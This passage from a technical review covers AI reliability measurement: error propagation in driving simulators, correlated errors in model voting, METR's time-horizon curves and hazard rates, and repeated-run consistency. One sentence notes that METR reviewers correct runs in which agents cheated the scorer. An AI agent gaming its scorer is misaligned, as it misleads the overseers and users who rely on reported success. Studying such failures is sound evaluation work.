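The formula assumes that errors reach a module only from the stage immediately before it, that the two detectors err independently once the weather is known, and that each module's own error rate is constant. Pan, Zhang and colleagues justify the constant rate by citing safety standards that require consistent performance. This justification seems weak, because a learned module may not meet that requirement.

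I would have expected the sum to cause more trouble. With two detectors, one can cover for the other, so a single missed detection should do little harm and two at once should do a lot. But in the formula, the effect of two simultaneous misses is just the sum of their separate effects.

### What the simulator showed

To get data, the researchers built a tool that corrupts the messages passing between modules in a driving simulator. It adds noise to camera images or deletes points from laser scans, at chosen times and with chosen probabilities. The probabilities, taken from published tests of detectors in bad weather, were 40% for the camera and 25% for the laser in snow, 55% and 50% in rain, and 60% for both in fog. The researchers ran seven 200-second scenarios 30 times each. One had clear weather and no injected errors. Three had constant bad weather, and the other three had intermittent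 bad weather, with errors injected only between seconds 50 and 100 and between seconds 150 and 200.

They compared the propagation model with a constant-rate Poisson model and two growth models, Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz. They fitted each model to the first 180 seconds and predicted the number of errors in the last 20. All of the models did about equally well in constant weather, but the propagation model had a clearly lower average error when the weather changed. Zheng and colleagues report that the 2024 version also beat constant-rate and varying-rate Poisson models on shorter simulated runs.

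The changing-weather result is less impressive than it looks, because the weather was bad for all of the last 20 seconds, the period being predicted, but for only 80 of the first 180. Suppose localisation makes 2 errors per second in bad weather and 0.5 in good. A constant-rate model fitted to the first 180 seconds estimates about 1.17 errors per second and predicts 23 errors in the last 20 seconds, when the expected number is 40. A Poisson model with a variable for good or bad weather would predict this correctly without modelling error propagation, but the comparison did not include one. The propagation formula also uses detection errors up to the moment it predicts for. If the researchers gave it the detection errors from the last 20 seconds, it had information that the Poisson models lacked.

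The simulator results support the claim that upstream errors help to predict downstream ones when conditions change. They do not yet show that errors propagate, because the shared weather could also explain the link. An experimenter could settle this by corrupting the camera in clear weather and counting the extra localisation errors.

### What the 2026 method adds

Localisation errors come without labels showing whether they began in the localisation module or resulted from an upstream error. The usual estimation method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at the model's parameters, calculates the probability that each earlier detection error caused each localisation error, updates the parameters and repeats. It compares every error with every earlier upstream error, so ten times as many errors take a hundred times as much computation.

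The 2026 method cuts the record into windows and looks for an error's causes only within the same window. This is much faster on long records, but an error near the end of a window may trigger errors in the next one, which the method wrongly attributes to the localisation module itself. In the numerical test with windows of 10 time units, about a third of the triggered errors fell outside the window of the error that caused them. The estimate of λ₀ was 0.533 against a true value of 0.5, and the estimates of α were about 0.25 against a true value of 0.3.

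Windows of 50 units lost only about 7% of triggered errors, and the estimates were close to the true values. By a statistical test, 50 was the best length at all four record lengths, from 500 to 5,000 units. This is about 15 times the average delay between a detection error and its consequence, and a system with slower consequences would presumably need longer windows. The full method was not exact either, and its estimates of λ₀ averaged 0.481 over 100 simulated records.

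This makes it practical to fit the model to logs from a real fleet. Pan, Zhang and colleagues list that as future work, so all the evidence for the model so far comes from simulation.

### Several models and a vote

Engineers add redundancy to make errors less common. In N-version programming, an old idea in software engineering, separate teams write the same program and a voter takes the majority output. Machida (2019) applied this to machine learning and distinguished model diversity, where different models receive the same input, from input diversity, where the inputs also differ, as with two cameras at different angles.

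A system with two models can act when they agree and call a human when they disagree. Let p₁ and p₂ be the models' error rates and p₁₂ the probability that both are wrong. For a yes/no question, the system gives a wrong answer with probability p₁₂ and calls a human with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁₂. If both models err 5% of the time and independently, the system is wrong 0.25% of the time and calls a human 9.5% of the time. If they share half of their errors, it is wrong 2.5% of the time and calls a human 5% of the time. An operator who watches the number of calls might think the second system is better.

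With three models and a majority vote, the system is wrong when at least two models are:

P(wrong) = p₁₂ + p₁₃ + p₂₃ − 2p₁₂₃.

If three models each err independently 5% of the time, the probability that at least two err is 3 × 0.0025 − 2 × 0.000125 = 0.725%, about a seventh of one model's error rate.

The simplest model of shared errors is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers have long used for redundant hardware. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to three language-model agents that answer the same request and vote. In the model, a fraction of each agent's errors come from a common cause that makes all three err at once, and the rest are independent. The table gives the error rate of the vote when each agent errs 5% of the time.

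| Share of each model's errors with a common cause | Vote of three models | Vote of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Even a 20% share of common errors doubles the error of the three-model vote. Adding more models then hardly helps, because voting cannot remove errors that all the models make. *More Agents, More Reliable?* adds a second limit, the reliability of the voter. If the voter fails with probability v and the agents defeat the vote with probability Φ, the system fails with probability v + (1 − v)Φ, which is never below v. The paper also notes that if each answer is a list of codes and the vote is on each code separately, two agents that leave out different codes do no harm, because each code still gets two votes out of three.

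### Hard inputs

Models can fail together without a common cause in the engineering sense if the same inputs are difficult for all of them. Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and each model errs on 1% of them, that 10% are hard and each model errs on 41% of them, and that the models err independently on any given input. Each model's average error rate is then 5%. The vote is wrong on 0.03% of easy inputs and 37% of hard ones, or 3.7% overall. Voting therefore cuts the error rate by about a quarter, rather than by the supposed factor of seven.

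The benefit of redundancy therefore also depends on the operational profile. If hard inputs became twice as common, the vote's error rate would double to about 7.4%. Machida points out in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System* that, in practice, nobody can list all the inputs a model gets wrong or know exactly how often each input occurs. Machida therefore summarises diversity in two measures, one for how similar the models' abilities are and one for how the inputs depend on each other. These are workable substitutes, but they have to be estimated from a test set, and the estimates will be inaccurate if the test set has too few hard inputs.

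Voting can increase the error rate on hard cases. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine workers whose error rate changes in a shared failure state. If their error rate in that state is 60%, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time and a vote of nine 73%. The paper also compares ways of collecting the votes. If three team leaders each gather three votes and pass on only their team's majority, the final answer is wrong 0.016% of the time when workers make independent errors at a rate of 5%. That is nearly five times as often as with a direct vote of nine. If the leaders pass on the vote counts instead, the error rate is the same as with a direct vote.

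*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the error of large committees does not fall to zero when their members' errors are positively correlated. It adds that correlation can change how many votes a committee should require when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

### How correlated are errors in practice?

Machida (2019) counted the shared errors of three neural networks on 2,520 test images. The networks were wrong on 130, 247 and 157 images respectively. If their errors were independent, the first and third would both be wrong on about 8 images, but they were both wrong on 96. All three were wrong on 64 images, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. A majority vote needs at least two correct networks, and at least two were wrong on at least 96 images, or 3.8%. With independent errors,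 this would happen on 1.4% of images. The best single network was wrong on 5.2%.

A 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues measured the same thing for other kinds of classifier, in intrusion detection and in predicting hospital readmissions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the study found joint errors 3.53 times as common as independence predicts, and a correlation φ of 0.61 between errors. The ratio depends on the error rate, so it doesn't carry over to more accurate models. If the classifiers have equal error rates, the two numbers imply a rate of about 20%, and at that rate the ratio can't be much above 5. With the same φ and a 5% error rate, joint errors would be about 13 times as common as under independence.

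*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) ran 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on an average of 387 inputs. Majority votes among three versions failed on an average of 131, which the paper calls clear evidence for the approach. This threefold improvement is probably worth having where failures are serious, but if the versions had failed independently, the average for majority votes would have been below half an input.

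The paper also reports that 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions. Most of these groups contained at least two of the 27 versions that never failed, so they couldn't lose a vote. These made up 10,296 of the 17,296 possible groups. Of the other 7,000, only 1,548, or 22%, had no failures.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure for this, the share of the gain expected under independence that voting achieves. In the example with easy and hard inputs, voting would cut the error rate from 5% to 0.7% under independence but cuts it only to 3.7%, so the share is about 31%. The measure can make a very reliable system look better than it is. For the average failure counts of the 48 programs, the share is 66%, although the votes failed about 290 times as often as they would have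 if the versions were independent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran a controlled experiment of 18,000 missions in which one language-model agent did part of a task and handed it to another. A program with fixed rules judged the results, not a language model. When both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. Using a different model for one agent significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures, both here and in two other arrangements of agents. Choosing that model from another vendor made no further difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis.

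The 90% figure probably overstates how much two copies of a model share blind spots. In a handoff, the second agent works from the first agent's output, so some of the joint failures will be propagated errors of the kind Pan, Zhang and colleagues study. The drop after changing the model is better evidence of shared blind spots, because the handoff stayed the same.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that the measure depends on how often each agent fails. If one agent fails on 5% of missions and the other on 20%, they can both fail on at most a quarter of the missions in which either fails, however closely related their failures are. A change in failure rates can therefore look like a change in how strongly the failures are related, and the researchers found cases where this reversed the order of two conditions. The odds ratio, which they use for their main comparisons, does not have this limit.

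### Reliability without assuming independence

Assuming that failures are independent overestimates the reliability of backups that tend to fail together, such as two detectors that miss the same obstacles, because it leaves out most of their joint failures. It underestimates the reliability of a chain in which both agents must succeed when their failures are positively correlated. If two agents each succeed 95% of the time and always fail together, the chain succeeds 95% of the time, but independence predicts about 90%. The assumption is therefore dangerous for backups and reviewers, such as an agent that checks the work of another copy of itself.

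Simple bounds still hold without any assumption about dependence. A chain of four agents that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds between 80% and 95% of the time. If each succeeds only 75% of the time, the lower bound is zero and therefore useless.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that fitting a statistical model of the dependence instead can give a false sense of security. With a common choice, the Gaussian one-factor copula, one estimates how often three or four agents fail together from how often pairs do. If real failures follow another pattern, more data narrows the interval around the wrong reliability estimate until it excludes the true value, and the output gives no sign of the error.

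Their own method uses only measured frequencies. In the example of three models voting on easy and hard inputs, each model errs 5% of the time and each pair errs together 1.69% of the time. Suppose a tester has measured these rates but not how often all three models err together. The vote's error rate is 3 × 1.69% minus twice this triple rate. The triple rate could be anything from 0 to 1.69%, so the vote's error rate is between 1.7% and 5.1%. Measuring the triple rate, 0.69%, fixes the vote's error rate at 3.7%.

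For more agents, a standard optimisation technique called linear programming searches all the joint patterns consistent with the measurements and reports the least favourable. The method also widens each measured frequency to a confidence interval, so that the result allows for a limited sample. On a chain of four agents, the guaranteed reliability rose from 25% to 41% when the researchers supplied 14 measured frequencies instead of 10. (Four agents have four single rates and six pairs, and the extra four are presumably the triples.)

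This is similar in spirit to conservative Bayesian inference. But the guarantee applies only to missions like those in the test, which Bhardwaj and colleagues generated with a program, so it doesn't cover a change in the operational profile.

### From provoked failures to failure rates in use

Hardware engineers convert provoked failures into normal ones with an acceleration factor. Zheng and colleagues define it as the system's life under normal conditions divided by its life under stress, so that

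time to failure in normal use = A × time to failure under stress.

For heat, the acceleration factor A usually comes from the Arrhenius equation, in which the rate of a chemical reaction is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy the reaction needs to start, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. With E = 0.7 electronvolts, running a chip at 125°C instead of 55°C gives A ≈ 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to about nine years of use.

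Heat testing can predict chip failures only if heat speeds up the process that would eventually destroy the chip anyway, rather than causing a new one. The speed-up factor must also be the same for early and late failures. Engineers test at several temperatures to check that the equation for the effect of heat holds before they extrapolate to a lower temperature.

For learned systems, Hong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of acceleration. In use-rate acceleration, the tester runs the system more often. If a chatbot gets 100 requests a day and the tester sends 10,000, the acceleration factor A is 100, as long as the requests have the same mix as in real use and don't affect each other. This is the only kind where the factor is known in advance. The other two kinds change the inputs, as Faddi and colleagues did with attacks, or the environment, such as the weather.

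When an experiment uses altered inputs, the acceleration factor depends on how often such inputs occur outside the laboratory. Suppose a classifier misreads 60% of attacked images. If attackers alter one image in 10,000, attacks cause 6 failures per 100,000 images, and the acceleration factor is 10,000. If they alter one image in 100, attacks cause 600 failures per 100,000 images, and the factor is 100. In Hong and colleagues' formula, the experiment measures p_j, the chance that an attack succeeds, but the failure rate also depends on λ_j, the rate at which attacks arrive, which can't be found by testing the classifier.

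The factor can also change when the developer retrains. Suppose retraining cuts the failure rate on attacked images from 60% to 30% but raises it on ordinary images from 10% to 13%. Adversarial training often has a side effect like this, and it considerably reduced the precision of Dong and colleagues' wheeled robot. If attacks are rare in service, failures there rise by almost a third even though failures under attack in the laboratory halve. The ratio of the two rates falls from 6 to 2.3, so a factor measured before retraining would be wrong afterwards.

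The driving simulator comes closer to a usable conversion. Its injection probabilities are meant to match real detectors in real fog, so the acceleration comes mainly from simulating more fog than drivers meet. If 1% of driving takes place in fog, the factor for fog is 100. An analyst could correct for this by weighting each scenario by how common its weather is, as importance sampling does. The result would still depend on whether the simulated localisation module reacts to a missed detection as a real car's does.

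None of these experiments measured an acceleration factor, which would require failure records and exposure for the same version of a system both in the laboratory and in service. Zheng and colleagues' repository contains laboratory failures of a classifier, simulated perception errors and disengagements from road tests, but these come from different systems and can't be paired.

Estimating the factor does not take an enormous amount of data. If failures are independent, 25 failures in service and many more in the laboratory would give a standard error of about 20%. Showing that the factor holds for the next version is harder and takes at least a second pair of records. A factor that changed with every version would be useless for prediction, so I expect most attempts to fail at this step.

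Provoked failures can be useful even without a factor to convert them into a failure rate in normal use. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest testing agents with corrupted memory, unauthorised tools and injected crashes, mainly to check that the system detects the problem, contains it and recovers. A developer who sees an agent carry on as normal after a tool returns nonsense has found a fault worth fixing, however often tools do that.

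## Benchmark runs of AI agents: success against task length

AI agents fail often enough on ordinary tasks that researchers do not need to provoke failures. Researchers still need a measure of exposure, because an agent that succeeds on half of its tasks may be very good or very poor, depending on the tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures exposure as the time a skilled person needs for the same task.

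### The time-horizon curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each agent tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every run as a success or a failure.

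For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for the chance of success on a task of length t:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b).

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic because it is a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The agent succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h(1/p − 1)^(1/b), so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b = 1 and about a sixth if b = 0.8. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

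The formula comes from psychometrics, where it relates a test-taker's ability to the difficulty of a question. It is also a standard survival curve. If human minutes are treated as time, S(t) is the probability that the agent has not yet failed after t minutes' worth of work, and the curve implies a hazard, which is 1/(h + t) when b = 1. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would then fail at a rate of 0.1 per hour at the start of a task and 0.05 per hour after ten hours' worth of work.

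Task length here means hours of human work, not agent running time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Constant hazard or falling hazard

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) popularized the survival reading and proposed that the hazard is constant. The chance of success on a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, and that agents at the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

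If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's published charts for six agents. The exponential has one parameter and the log-logistic has two, and the exponential fitted better for some agents and worse for others. Ord did no formal test and described the result as only suggestive.

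People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 0.4% success at 12 hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%. People may correct their mistakes better than agents do. Ord noted that the chart also pools people of different ability, which would produce the same slow decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

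Hamilton (January 2026) fitted Weibull curves, which allow the hazard to rise or fall, to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, so the hazard fell as a task went on. It was 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for people. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their shape parameters showed no clear trend. On this account, agents were making fewer errors without becoming more like people, who rarely fail once they are well into a task.

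This persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The better fit alone was weak evidence, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord found it convincing that the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve did no better than METR's own log-logistic curve, with seven models favouring each. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compared about eleven curves by how well they predicted results for task families left out of the fit. The best was a log-logistic with the same b for all models, and the Weibull did about as well as most of the others. The comparison did not include a constant-hazard curve.

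### What the choice of curve changes

The three curves agree in the range with the most data but differ in the range an operator needs. The table is for an agent with a 50% horizon of 600 minutes.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 193 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 6% |
| Log-logistic, b = 0.8 | 106 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 91 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |

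For constant hazard, the 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 1/69, of the 50% horizon. For the log-logistic, it is 99^(−1/0.8), or 1/312. The log-logistic and Weibull curves give similar 80% horizons, but their 99% horizons differ almost fourfold. The size of this gap depends on the fitted parameters, and Ord quotes a twentyfold gap.

If a company gave this agent a hundred ten-minute tasks a day, there would be about one failure a day under the constant-hazard model, between three and four under the log-logistic, and nearly six under the Weibull. A manager deciding how many people should check the agent's work would want to know which model is right.

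METR has too few tasks to determine whether the log-logistic or the Weibull fits better. On two-minute tasks, the log-logistic predicts a 1.0% failure rate and the Weibull 2.2%. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 700 different two-minute tasks, but METR's current suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. This is why METR gives no 99% horizons, and it adds that a few broken tasks could distort them.

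Failures on easy tasks also affect the headline number, the 50% horizon. The log-logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had never failed a task under 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

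The suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable agents reliably. METR (2026) enlarged it by 34% in January 2026, but in its progress report for February, METR (2026) still described it as nearly saturated. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Beyond that point, even an agent's 50% horizon is partly an extrapolation.

### Why one curve cannot show the hazard

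METR's data do not record how far into a task an agent got, so they cannot directly show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it progresses, as Hamilton's result seems to suggest. Each task has one length, and the curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. If tasks also differ in difficulty, the hazard can seem to fall even when it does not fall within any single task, as in the frailty example earlier.

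Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Ruiqi Zhao worked out how much it matters in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). The simplest case is b = 1. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, and the hazards are exponentially distributed across tasks with mean 1/h. Averaging the constant-hazard curves gives exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve. No amount of data on single runs could distinguish this from the case where all tasks are alike and the hazard falls as the agent works.

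Rising hazards can produce the same curve. An agent's hazard might climb so steeply that, for any one kind of task, the agent nearly always succeeds up to some length and nearly always fails beyond it. If that length ranges from five minutes for some kinds of task to fifty hours for others, the average success rate over all of them declines gently as tasks get longer.

Zhao's general result uses a model in which the chance of success on a task is

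exp(−Z(t/s)^w).

Here Z is the task's difficulty, s sets the time scale and w is the shape of the hazard within a task. The hazard falls if w is below 1, is constant if w is 1 and rises if w is above 1. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope b is compatible with every w of b or more. A Weibull fit also gives only a minimum for w. A fitted shape of 0.6 therefore rules out the faster-falling hazards with w below 0.6, but leaves constant and rising hazards possible.

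The proof assumes that the spread of difficulty Z is the same for long tasks as for short ones, and there is some evidence against this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. It seems likely that METR's five-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for an AI as its twenty-minute ones. Reading the results as a survival curve would mean that agents make almost no mistakes between the second minute and the thirtieth and then start making them again, which seems much less likely.

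A curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better than the log-logistic curve on all twelve measures that Nguyen and Fithian used. Because of the flat stretch, lengthening the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was a much smaller improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The task lengths are uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. A 20-hour rating is more likely to be too high than too low, so this noise tends to inflate the longest horizons. METR's rough correction cuts them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

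### What repeated runs add

METR ran each task several times, and the agreement between runs indicates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which the curve does not show. If they differ a lot, an agent will tend to succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. If they are equally difficult, its successes and failures will be scattered at random across them.

Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent and only task length mattered, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would all succeed or all fail. The actual share was 83%. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

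Zhao turns this agreement into an estimate of w. If runs of the same task are independent of each other, the chance that two of them both succeed is the square of the chance for one, which is exp(−2Z(t/s)^w). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/w) times longer. This is true whatever the task's difficulty, so it is also true of the average over tasks:

chance that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/w) × t).

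The analyst can therefore solve for w by measuring how far the two-run curve lies to the left of the one-run curve. For an agent with b = 0.8, on tasks at its 50% horizon, two runs both succeed 33% of the time if the hazard falls with w = 0.8, 36% if it is constant and 43% if it rises with w = 2. If the hazard rises more steeply within each task, the tasks must differ more to produce the same gentle curve, so the two runs agree more often. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the middle third of its tasks, both runs succeed on 1/3 + 1/12, or 42%, of all tasks, which suggests a rising hazard.

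The first two figures differ by three points, about the sampling error with 200 tasks, so the method can detect a steep rise but not a gentle one.

### The reanalysis of METR's data

Ruiqi Zhao applied this method to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs on the original 170 tasks and 24,008 on the enlarged suite. The two suites share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent check on the first. After excluding models with fewer than 60 usable tasks, Zhao had 33 models for the original suite and 20 for the enlarged one, and focused mainly on frontier models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table gives the number of frontier models whose 95% interval for w lay entirely above 1, meaning a rising hazard.

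| Data used | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs launched in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed with human baselines | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | not available | 0 of 6 |

Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no interval lay entirely in the range that indicates a falling hazard. This appears to reverse Hamilton's conclusion, but Zhao describes it as a failure to find falling hazards, which is weaker than evidence against them.

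The evidence for rising hazards is also weaker than the first row suggests. Runs launched together may fail together because of a server fault, and the method would wrongly attribute their agreement to a difference in difficulty. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, but only five of the ten frontier models in the enlarged suite had enough such pairs. A direct check found no correlation within batches, but in simulations the check usually missed moderate correlation.

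The third row is more troubling. When the enlarged suite was restricted to tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the result disappeared for all nine models that had shown it. Losing 29% of the tasks would normally widen an interval by about a fifth. A rising hazard requires 1/w to be below 1, and its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 0.21 to 0.56. Wider intervals alone would therefore not have removed the result, so the estimates must have moved as well.

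Across all eligible models in the enlarged suite, the median estimate of 1/w was 0.66 for the whole suite, 0.78 for the human-timed tasks and 0.98 for the tasks with estimated times. The whole-suite figure may be lower than the other two because the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty at the same rated length. Pooling them would then add to the apparent differences between tasks and make hazards appear to rise. Zhao lists the mixture of tasks and errors in the human times as possible explanations but does not choose between them. The set of models also differed for the estimated-time tasks.

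Some of the estimates are rather extreme. For Claude Opus 4.5, w is about 2.8, which, taken at face value, means that the hazard more than triples each time the work already done doubles. Compounding errors could produce this pattern, but the same numbers would appear if longer tasks were harder from the start. Telling these explanations apart requires the prefix assumption, that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and this did not hold in Zhao's own experiments on a simple arithmetic task.

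### The chance that every run succeeds

Researchers often report repeated runs as the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, usually written pass^k. This is easy to confuse with pass@k, which normally means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. As k increases, pass^k falls while pass@k rises.

The best-known figures come from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents process refunds and change bookings. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites its result that GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25%. That is still far more than the 1.9% expected if every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, so the tasks GPT-4o completed all eight times must mostly be ones that are easy for it.

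If a customer-service department receives eight different requests drawn at random from this mix, the agent has a 1.9% chance of handling all of them correctly. The 25% applies when an operator runs the same request eight times, as when one kind of refund recurs every day.

Agreement between runs also determines how much a second attempt helps. With GPT-5's pattern of thirds, and again assuming that the middle third succeed half the time, the agent fails half of its first attempts. A second attempt succeeds after only one in six of those failures, compared with one in two if attempts were independent. Retrying therefore helps little on tasks near an agent's horizon, even when the first failure can be reliably detected.

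According to Ruiqi Zhao, Merlet Echavarría found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% time horizon. If every task had the same constant hazard, that length would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon.

Khanal and colleagues designed a benchmark to measure how repeated success changes with task length. It has 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by the estimated time a person would need, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours. They ran ten open-source models three times on each task, with and without an added memory system, and completed 23,392 runs. They recorded partial credit as well as full success because few runs complete the longest tasks.

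The effect of task length depended heavily on the kind of work. Average partial credit in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single hazard per human minute can't describe both, since a document that takes a person two hours to read may take an agent only a few tool calls. For all ten models, the memory system either lowered partial credit on long tasks or did not improve it.

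They also divide the variance of success rates between long tasks by the variance between short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middling ones, and they treat high variance as a mark of capability. This finding is probably less interesting than it seems, because the variance of a success rate is greatest near 50%, so the ratio mostly reflects each model's average success rates. For example, if each task is either always or never solved, a strong model that solves 95% of short tasks and 50% of long ones has a ratio of about 5, while a weak one that solves 40% and 10% has a ratio of about 0.4.

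Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate consistency from accuracy altogether. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.) Each model attempted each task five times. The consistency score for one task is

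(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, and the overall score is the average over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

An agent that always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest has perfect consistency. One that has a 60% chance of solving each task would have a consistency score of about 0.23. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but the first succeeds in all five runs on 60% of tasks, while the second does so on about 8%.

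Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve across both benchmarks. The study compared the models on twelve measures, including how well agents cope with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats, and whether their stated confidence matches their success. Over 24 months, the overall score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Confidence calibration and compliance with rules, such as checking a customer's identity, improved noticeably.

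Consistency is a poor measure of progress, though, because it rewards failing a task every time. A task that an agent never solves scores 1. If a better model solves it half the time, the expected score over five runs drops to 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, and suggest that large models have more ways to solve a problem, which makes them vary more between runs. Small models may also fail more tasks on every run. Reporting pass^5 alongside consistency would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that fails everything has a pass^5 of zero.

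Comparing models is also difficult because Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness where they could but had to leave reasoning models at their providers' default settings. They used one set of tools and prompts for each benchmark, and accept that another set might have produced different results.

### From benchmark tasks to deployed use

To predict failures in service, an operator would need to know how the benchmark's tasks compare with its own. METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR later found that success fell substantially when the scoring covered the quality of the whole result, not only whether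 it passed the tests.

The length of a task also depends on who does it. When METR timed people on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. An agent with a ten-hour horizon in contractor time would therefore have a horizon of 33 minutes to 2 hours in maintainer time. METR's human times come mostly from people new to the project, so a manager who estimates a task from an experienced employee's speed will expect too much of the agent.

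In some fields, the time a task takes a human may not predict whether an agent succeeds. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found little relation between the two on video tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. Where task length predicts little, an operator can't use the time-horizon curve to estimate how many failures a workload will produce, whichever hazard function is right.

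The failure rate in service could also be higher or lower than in test runs because conditions differ. METR's reviewers look for runs that cheated the scorer and change their scores, whereas a customer might accept such a result as a success. On the other hand, a person working with an agent can correct it partway through, which METR's fully autonomous runs do not allow.

A company with its own queue of tasks could avoid most of these problems by testing the agent on a random sample of them, as testers do with classifiers. By running 300 tasks once each, it could estimate a 10% failure rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, without fitting a curve or timing humans. Running some of the tasks several times would show whether retries are worthwhile, and service logs could later show whether the failure rate holds.

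## Step-by-step experiments: does a task get harder as it gets longer?

METR's records show whether an agent finished a task, but not where a failed run went wrong. Experimenters can find where errors occur by building tasks from many small steps with known answers and checking each one.

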